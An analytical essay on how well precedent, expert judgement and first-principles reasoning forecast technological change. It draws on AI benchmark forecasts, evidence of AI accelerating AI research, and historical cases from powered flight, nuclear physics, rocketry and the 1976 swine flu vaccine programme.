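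Experts may be more useful here if they assess the causes of cost changes, which they can probably do, and the numbers come from historical data. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026), Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each part of a technology is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site. They then gave each part the range of learning rates that similar parts had shown in the past. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. This test isn't as good as a forecast made in advance, since everybody involved could know how those technologies had turned out.

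## Scored forecasts of AI progress

Most tests of AI systems are only a few years old, whereas solar panels have decades of price records, and few forecasts about these tests have come due. The largest batch comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and similar subjects. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because they wanted to know whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds.

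By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* highlights four surprises about AI. Three involve the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text), which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI systems. The fourth is that AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave the actual outcome.

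| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups, by contrast, overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000. The actual amount was about 10,000.

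So the experts came closer on AI but missed by more on climate technology. People may expect a lot of progress in the field they work in, and AI did progress a lot. This would explain both results more simply than the experts' knowledge of AI, which might explain only the first.

Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat "no change" and trend extrapolation, two rules that require no expertise. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median probably beat "no change", but there was no sign that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute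 attributes the success of these rules partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The four AI surprises are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all depend on the rapid improvement of language models. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts', so the results would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. If their outcomes have a correlation of one half, they carry only as much information as 1.6 independent outcomes. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The institute also chose to highlight these four from a larger set of resolved questions about AI progress.

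### Why the AI forecasts were too low

Trend extrapolation, which is a form of precedent, did at least as well as the human forecasters, so the results don't discredit precedent in general. But that comparison pools the AI questions with questions about nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, so it doesn't show that trend extrapolation would have worked for AI.

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores for each June up to 2025. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems in the MATH benchmark. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about half by 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%. Their forecasts were also too low for MMLU (57.1%, against an actual 67.5%), but slightly too high for a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them. When Steinhardt scored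 a second round in 2023, the professional forecasters had again underestimated progress, while his own forecasts and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were about right.

MATH was only a few months old when the first contest began, so there was hardly any trend to extend. By the summer of 2022, the best score had risen from about 7% to 50% in under a year. A straight line through those two scores would have reached 100% by the middle of 2023, when the best score was about 70%. Scores can't exceed 100%, so progress had to slow at some point, but the past scores didn't show when. Still, a participant in the 2022 tournament who leaned towards extending the trend would probably have done better than one who leaned towards no change.

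On the benchmarks, the most likely mistake was trusting a steep and very recent trend too little. Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on political questions, where things usually stay as they are, so they may naturally have expected too little change here as well.

The olympiad was different because there was no series of medals to extrapolate, so forecasters had to choose a reference class. They could have compared it with other famous challenges for AI, some of which took decades, or with the predictions of AI researchers, which have often been too optimistic. Both comparisons suggest a long wait, whereas a comparison with the exams that language models had recently begun to pass suggests a short one. A probability alone doesn't show which comparison a forecaster had in mind, but 2.3% is hard to justify from the exams.

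Even someone who chose the exams and trusted the trend might have forecast too low, because progress sped up between the tournament and the olympiad.

### A trend that had already broken once

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark can't serve for long because each covers only a narrow range of ability. For a similar index limited to mathematics, Epoch assumes that the probability of a model answering a question correctly is

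1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. A model one unit better is right 73% of the time, and one five units better is right 99.3% of the time. After that, only harder questions can reveal any further improvement. As long as some models have taken both the old tests and the new ones, researchers can place all of them on one scale. They need new tests often. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years.

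On the main index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models. It has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, so at 6 points a year the best model in June 2025 would have scored about 140, but it scored 147.5.

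A second measure shows a similar change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR at first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. It also suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* describes the later update, which used more models and longer tasks and confirmed that growth had sped up, to roughly 10-fold a year. Someone who relied on the old rate for two years would have expected an 11-fold increase instead of a 100-fold one.

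Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such breaks are real by comparing eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. But on each measure, several curves that bend steadily upwards did nearly as well. The past data therefore didn't show whether progress had changed pace once or was still accelerating, and the two possibilities imply very different futures.

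The fourth measure was WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch suggests that AI companies haven't trained their models for such conditions, though the test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train on the results directly.

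Tournaments need questions with clear answers, so this one probably had the same slant toward work that is easy to mark. A superforecaster whose forecast for the MATH benchmark was much too low may have been more accurate about work that is harder to mark.

### Above the line again

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on Epoch's index, beating the previous record of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A straight line through the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 gives about 168 for that date, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend.

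None of the 13 earlier models was more than about 2 points from the line, so Fable's 6-point gap is unlikely to be the usual scatter. Measurement error is harder to rule out, since Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5, the record-holder in June, is more than 6 points wide. Epoch had also just changed its scoring method, but that moved recent models' scores by only about 1 point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but they call the score "just one data point".

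### Why feedback would break the trend

A fitted line assumes that progress will continue at its past rate, whatever produced it. The feedback argument starts from the cause. AI improves because people do research, and some of that research is work that AI can learn to do. Once AI does it well, research goes faster and produces better AI, which can speed up research again. In a simple form,

pace of progress = *r* × *s*,

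where *r* is the pace that people would achieve alone and *s* is the speed-up from AI's help. While AI is too weak to help, *s* is 1 and progress follows the same path whether or not the argument is right. No amount of data from that period can test it, just as a bridge's record with light trucks doesn't show how much weight would make the steel give way.

*s* now seems to be well above 1 in at least one company. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that already included the first reasoning models.

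*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports an estimate that depends a good deal on the analysis. The main calculation, which used Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

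AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This claim is broader than METR's, which covers well-specified tasks and may not apply to messier work.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change in pace. It tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the change. If that is right and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

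Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the matter, but the public record alone is certainly weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out.

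Mowshowitz also reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Both had thought seriously about feedback but, like the tournament's forecasters, still underestimated the acceleration. On the other hand, Mowshowitz puts the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025 and built around AI speeding up AI research. That is a success for first-principles reasoning, since extending the earlier trend would not have predicted an acceleration. But it is only one success, and the argument's supporters had disagreed widely about the timing and size of the effect.

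### Why one acceleration doesn't settle the argument

Versions of the feedback argument differ over what happens after the first speed-up. Suppose the pace has just doubled, so that a year's progress now takes six months. Each further step of the same size makes AI more helpful, but the remaining research problems may also get harder.

If AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, each step is quicker than the last. If each step takes 20% less time, the first three take 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months, and any number of steps would fit into 30 months. That can't continue forever, but a great deal could happen before something stopped it. If the two effects cancel out, every step takes six months. If the difficulty grows faster and each step takes 20% longer, the fifth takes more than a year, and progress is then slower than it was before AI started to help. All of these paths begin with the same doubling.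 METR's finding is therefore evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but much weaker evidence for the strong version in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in which many years of progress take place within months.

A bottleneck could also limit the speed-up. Suppose writing code takes half of a researcher's time and other work takes the rest. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and nothing else changes, research goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research could only double in speed. Kwa, a researcher at METR, and his readers have discussed such limits. One reader who works on products said that when code is quick to write, a team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. The limit also rises if AI learns to do the other half of the work.

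One would therefore see a doubling both shortly before hitting this limit and early in a runaway process. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours the second possibility. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so other people can't examine the evidence that would best tell the two apart.

The acceleration of 2024 is a useful precedent. According to Epoch AI, its index began growing 90% faster in April of that year, a change it links to reasoning models and a new emphasis in training. The top score then followed almost a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, so the acceleration did not start a runaway, at least during that period. A new method can speed up progress once without making another speedup more likely. In 2026, however, METR attributes most of the increase to AI's help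 with research, which is the cause that the feedback argument requires.

People may also be slow to recognise a break even when they have inside information. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold meant to give early warning of AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

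Better measurements would help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Sarma and colleagues say the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities deserve trust. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute will then have a second round of results from the same people, though their accuracy in the first round was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risks.

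## Case histories from physics and engineering

Arguments about older technologies have known outcomes, and surviving letters and articles often show what people knew at the time. Historians can therefore work out which step of an argument failed, which they couldn't do from an average score. But case histories are a poor guide to how often such arguments succeed, because writers choose cases with memorable outcomes.

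### Powered flight

In 1901, anyone judging by precedent had good reason to doubt that people would soon fly. Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 on a flying machine and given up. Clément Ader had failed too, despite French government funding, and Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in glider crashes. Wright and Wright (1908), in *The Wright Brothers Aeroplane*, recalled that the public classed believers in flight with inventors of perpetual motion.

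The astronomer Simon Newcomb reached a similar conclusion mostly from first principles. In his 1901 magazine article *Is the Airship Coming?*, he pointed out that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and he expected the first successful one to carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a man would require a new metal or a new force. He also argued from precedent that inventors seldom solve the obvious problems that people have struggled with for centuries.

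Newcomb was right about the scaling. The Wright brothers had seen its effect as boys, when larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse than the original. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine with doubled dimensions can fly if it goes about 1.4 times as fast, which takes roughly 11 times the power. The scaling law implies that any design has a maximum size, but calculating that size requires figures for real engines and wings, and Newcomb gave none. He imagined wings made from a sheet of metal a millimetre thick, slightly lighter than aluminium and as stiff as a board. The Wrights used cloth on a wooden frame, stiffened with struts and wires.

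He also overlooked existing evidence. According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, Ader's machine hopped 185 feet in 1890 and Maxim's four-ton machine briefly lifted off its rails in 1894, so engines could already raise far more than an insect. In October 1903, Newcomb asked in an article quoted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) how an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet per second could stop without wrecking itself. Lilienthal had landed gliders safely many times, and the Wrights' aeroplane, which flew eight weeks later, moved through the air at only about 44 feet per second.

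In 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing, without offering an argument, that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any flying except ballooning.

The Wrights studied the same failures as everyone else but asked what had caused each one. Maxim and Ader had enough power to leave the ground but no good way to control a machine in the air, so the brothers worked on control before they thought about engines. In 1899, Wilbur Wright used a kite with a five-foot span to test his idea of twisting the wings, which showed that it worked before anyone risked his life on it.

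For the size of the wings, they trusted the standard figures. Designers calculated lift as

lift = *k* × *S* × *V*² × *C*,

where *S* is the wing area, *V* is the speed of the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and angle, and *k* is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat surface. The usual value of *k*, 0.005, was named after John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century engineer. *C* came from Lilienthal's tables. By these figures, the Wrights' 1901 glider should have lifted about 250 pounds in a 15-mile-an-hour wind, enough for itself and a pilot. NASA reports that it produced only a third of the predicted lift.

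The brothers concluded that *k* was closer to 0.0033, which lowers the prediction from 250 pounds to 165, still far too high. To find the rest of the error, they built a wind tunnel from a box and a fan and tested between 100 and 200 small wings that they cut and hammered from sheet steel. In the detailed tests, they changed one feature at a time. The work lasted from September to December 1901 and gave them the best wing data in the world.

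The Wright brothers had expected to find that Lilienthal's tables were wrong, but the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that they found them largely correct. The remaining gap probably arose because Lilienthal had measured a wing of a different shape, so his figures were sound but did not apply well to the Wrights' wing. The better value of Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, was not new. Wright noted in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that measurements by Samuel Langley, the Weather Bureau and a researcher named Dines all came to about two-thirds of Smeaton's figure. Designers had kept copying the old number although better ones were in print.

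The brothers' later claim that they "cast it all aside" is therefore a bit too strong. They kept what survived testing, and they checked their own results just as carefully. Their tables implied that the pressure on a square plate is greater at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, contrary to all earlier measurements. If the tables were right, a weathervane made of two plates set at 80 degrees to each other should not point straight into the wind. They made one, and it swung to the side as predicted.

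The propellers came closest to pure first-principles reasoning. The Wrights had hoped to borrow a theory from marine engineers, but after a century of using propellers, the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers argued about the problem for months, then calculated a design from their wind-tunnel data. Their propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Maxim or Langley had achieved.

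Langley had the better value of *k* years before the Wrights did, and he had flown large powered models. He also had $50,000 from the War Department, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, puts the cost of the Wrights' aeroplane at about $1,000, not counting their years of unpaid work. But Langley went from models to a full-size machine that he could test only by launching it with a man on board. He launched it twice, and it crashed into the Potomac both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. The Wrights had made nearly a thousand glides in the autumn of 1902 alone.

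### The chain reaction

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good experimental grounds. Physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, and each split released far more energy than the proton had carried. But nuclei are tiny and repel protons, so almost every proton misses. If each proton carries half a unit of energy, a hit releases 17 units, and one proton in ten million hits, then it takes five million units of energy to produce 17.

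Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech and looked for an exception. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could release four, and so on. Eighty doublings would turn one neutron into about 10²⁴, and nobody would have to supply the energy for each shot.

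Szilard's reasoning about chain reactions was correct, but it established only what would happen if a suitable element existed. Whether a chain reaction keeps going depends on how many new reactions each reaction causes on average. At 1.1, it grows until something stops it, while at 0.9, a hundred starting neutrons lead to about a thousand in total before it dies out. Szilard had no theory for predicting which elements, if any, would give a number above one. He patented the idea in 1934 and wrongly suspected beryllium. After years of fruitless searching, he wrote to the British Admiralty in December 1938 that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent.

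That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium. Szilard and others soon showed that each split released two or more neutrons on average. This still didn't prove that a chain reaction would work, because many neutrons escape or hit something else. If each split releases 2.5 neutrons, more than 40% must split another nucleus to keep the reaction going. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) notes that when Szilard drafted Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939, no laboratory experiment had shown that fission could proceed under the conditions of an explosion. The first controlled chain reaction took place in December 1942.

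Rutherford was right about the method he knew but wrong to extend his verdict to every other method. Szilard would have been equally wrong to announce in 1934 that nuclear power was coming. Instead, he replaced a vague question about the future with a measurement that a laboratory could make on one element after another. The search was worth doing even if the chance of success was small, because it was fairly inexpensive and so much was at stake.

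### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. No past case could help, because nobody had ever heated air this way. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take such a chance.

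*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists assessed the risk that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, in July 1945, Hans Bethe estimated that the chance of ignition was very low. He couldn't rule it out completely because he had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave the full argument a year after the test, in a secret Los Alamos report known as LA-602.

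They reasoned that nuclear burning could spread only if fusion produced energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Whenever they were unsure of a quantity, they used the value that made ignition most likely. In one version, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that met would fuse, although their electric charges nearly always keep them apart. They also assumed that each fusion would release as much usable energy as it plausibly could. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at roughly 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million.

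The three still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. A successful test of a small bomb was also weak evidence about later bombs up to a thousand times as powerful. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than LA-602 had assumed. *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, a later paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, concludes that neither the air nor the oceans can sustain such a reaction under any circumstances.

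### Castle Bravo

Los Alamos also designed the bomb for the Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15 megatons. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

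The bomb used a new solid fuel made of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. Most of the lithium was the more common lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a fast neutron can break lithium-7 into helium and tritium and emerge slower, still able to make more tritium from lithium-6. Lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when something hits it, although Ord and colleagues call the overlooked process a decay.

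Someone could have noticed the danger in advance. Physicists could work out from the masses of the nuclei that breaking up lithium-7 takes about 2.5 million electronvolts, and the fusion in the bomb releases neutrons with about 14 million. The reaction was therefore possible, and the only unknown was how often it would happen. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, note that both lithium-6 and lithium-7 were already of interest in the 1940s and 1950s, partly because fast neutrons can make tritium from either.

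It is much less clear that anyone could have predicted 15 megatons. The yield depended on many reactions that fed one another within a fraction of a millionth of a second, in a fuel nobody had tried before. Such a calculation can turn out too high or too low. The website Sonicbomb reports that another device in the same series fell far short of its predicted yield.

### Why one calculation was safer than the other

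LA-602 also omits a reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the amount of it in the atmosphere. The omission didn't affect the conclusion, because this reaction uses up a neutron without releasing another and so can't keep a fire going.

The more important difference is what the physicists were trying to calculate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller needed only to show that gains stayed below losses, so they could exaggerate every gain and check whether the conclusion still held. A moderate error would have reduced their margin without reversing the conclusion. The Bravo designers wanted the actual yield, so they had to include every important reaction at about the right rate, and leaving one out directly changed the answer.

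People then planned for the fallout as if the best estimate were close to the maximum. LA-602's method would have required them to calculate a worst case. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. If the designers had assumed that all of it was equally good fuel, they might have scaled 6 megatons up to 6 / 0.4 = 15. The exact match with the actual yield is luck, and it is easy to pick the right pessimistic assumption seventy years later. But even a crude calculation like this would have been a reason to keep people much further away.

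So an outsider in early 1954 could probably have told that the forecast deserved less trust than LA-602, but not in which direction it was wrong. The fuel was new, the designers had assumed how most of it would behave, and there was no margin for a mistake. These signs can help to estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, which is an input to Ord and colleagues' formula.

### The price of a rocket

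In 2001 and 2002, Elon Musk tried to buy Russian missiles for a project to send a small greenhouse to Mars, but thought the price was absurd. He worked out what a rocket's aluminium alloys, titanium, copper and carbon fibre would cost on the open market, and found that they came to about 2% of the usual price of a rocket. He then founded SpaceX to build cheaper rockets.

The calculation was quick, and it ruled out the cost of materials as the reason rockets are expensive. It did not show where the other 98% of the price goes. If a rocket costs $50 million, the remaining $49 million could be waste, or it could be wages for work that nobody can safely skip. Microchips are also made from cheap raw materials, but very few companies can make good ones.

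Musk's calculation also left out the cost of failed launches. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times between 2006 and 2008. A fuel leak caused a fire on the first flight. On the second, sloshing propellant sent the upper stage out of control. On the third, leftover thrust pushed the lower stage into the upper one just after they had separated. Nobody could have predicted these faults from a list of the rocket's metals. The fourth flight reached orbit in September 2008, when the company had almost run out of money. If each launch costs $7 million and one in four works, a successful launch costs $28 million, before counting the lost satellites.

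Precedent would have given a better estimate of the odds. New rockets often fail on their first flights, and several private rocket companies, including Beal Aerospace and Rotary Rocket, had closed in the years just before SpaceX began. Musk seems to have accepted that the odds were poor, since he has said he gave SpaceX about a 10% chance of success. He could use the materials calculation to judge how large the payoff might be, and a large payoff can justify a one-in-ten gamble for someone who can afford to lose the money.

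The gap turned out to be largely avoidable. By one NASA estimate, developing SpaceX's next rocket, the Falcon 9, in the agency's traditional way would have cost about $4 billion. SpaceX spent about $300 million. But many engineers had to discover which costs they could cut, and they learned this partly from the crashes.

### Known laws, few parts and cheap tests

First-principles reasoning worked best in these cases when the relevant laws were well established, only a few things interacted, and people could test their conclusions cheaply. LA-602 met the first two conditions, since it compared one rate of energy gain with one rate of loss. The Wrights faced a more complicated problem, but they split it into lift, control and power and tested each separately. Szilard knew the laws well enough to see what he needed, but he could find the right element only by experiment.

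Cheap tests seem to matter most, because they can make up for weakness in the other two. The Wrights' first calculations were wrong by a factor of three, but the error led only to a disappointing summer. SpaceX could survive three Falcon 1 failures partly because the rocket was small. The Bravo accident, by contrast, happened during the first full test of the design.

The condition that the relevant laws are known is the hardest to check beforehand. Unlike his dismissal of flying machines, Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth rested on a careful argument. He calculated from the temperature of the ground and how rock conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, and he insisted that geologists who wanted more time were contradicting physics. The true figure is about 4.5 billion years. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive heating, which nobody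 knew about when Kelvin began his work. Later geophysicists have put more of the blame on his assumption that the Earth's interior is solid and doesn't circulate. Either way, he had good reason to think he knew the relevant laws. The geologists, who judged from how slowly rocks form and wear away, were closer to the truth, although they couldn't say what was wrong with his physics.

### Which cases people remember

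Powered flight, the chain reaction and SpaceX are famous because somebody defied the experts and succeeded. Suppose 100 inventors reject precedent because of a first-principles argument, and ten of them succeed. If people remember nine of the successes but only five of the 90 failures, 64% of the remembered cases are successes, although the true success rate was 10%. Few people now remember Beal Aerospace, which could have made the same calculation about the price of metal as Musk did.

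The same selection makes sceptics look more foolish than they were. In the article where he dismissed the flying machine, Newcomb also dismissed a plan, funded by Congress, to make rain over Texas by setting off explosives in the sky. He was right about the rain plan, but that part is rarely quoted. People who turned away the inventors of perpetual motion machines were also right every time, but they are not remembered for it.

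People also exaggerate stories as they retell them. According to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Baron William Thomson Kelvin*, there is no known authentic source for the best-known remark about flight attributed to Kelvin, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. In his real letter, Kelvin expressed a lack of faith, which is easier to forgive than a claim of impossibility. Successful inventors embellish their own stories too, as the Wrights did when they wrote that they had thrown out all the existing data.

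A fairer sample would have to include people regardless of how they fared, for example the founders of every company that set out to build an orbital rocket between 1980 and 2005. Researchers could then record what each founder had calculated, how much money the founder had for tests, and what had happened to earlier companies. Without such a sample, the famous cases can help explain why a particular argument worked, but they can't show how likely the next one is to work.

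## Case histories from public policy

Governments can seldom test a policy as cheaply as the Wright brothers tested a wing. They often have to make a single choice for a whole country by a deadline, so officials tend to rely on whichever past case seems most similar.

### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In January 1976, influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training centre in New Jersey. Most of the sick recruits had the ordinary strain of the time, but the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in four, one of whom died. Further tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans, and people under 50 probably had no immunity.

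An advisory committee met on 10 March. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), which Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the US health secretary, one member summed up the argument for vaccinating everybody: the virus was new and could pass between people, a pandemic had always followed a new strain before, and enough vaccine could be made in time, which had never been possible before.

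The word "always" was based on very few cases, since experts had good records of only three pandemics, those of 1918, 1957 and 1968. If other new strains had infected a few hundred people and died out, probably nobody would have noticed. The committee therefore couldn't tell from the records how often a new strain fails to spread, which it most needed to know.

Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't discuss these figures. Three days later, the CDC's director, David Sencer, called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" in a memo. On 15 March, the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Few experts expected anything like 1918. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and then a 2% chance of being that severe, the chance of such a disaster was one in 2,500.

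The vaccination programme began in October and reached 45 million people in ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped the programme on 16 December because an unusual number of vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. Later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies about 450 extra cases.

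In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They also say that the CDC played down the 1918 pandemic and that one of Mathews's staff brought it up. But the second fact in Sencer's memo was the 1918 death toll.

Making the vaccine was reasonable. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and vaccination would have prevented half the deaths. Even at a 2% chance of a pandemic, the vaccine would have saved 500 lives on average, far more than the few dozen people who died of Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination. By October, however, nearly eight months had passed with no sign of the virus spreading. If the chance of a pandemic had fallen to 0.1%, the vaccine would have saved only about 25 lives on average, and the side effects could have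 cancelled the benefit.

In March, committee member Russell Alexander had asked at what point the government should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because immunity takes two weeks to develop and air travel could spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. That objection was serious, and the quiet summer was less reassuring than it seems, since the widespread outbreaks of 1918 began months after the first one. But Sencer's memo treated making the vaccine and using it as a single decision, so officials had no fixed point at which to review the evidence again.

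### Comparing likenesses and differences

Neustadt and the historian Ernest May later developed a method for handling such analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Decision-makers first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they only presume. They then list how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, before they discuss what to do. For each important presumption, they also ask which new facts would change their minds, which Neustadt and May call "Alexander's question".

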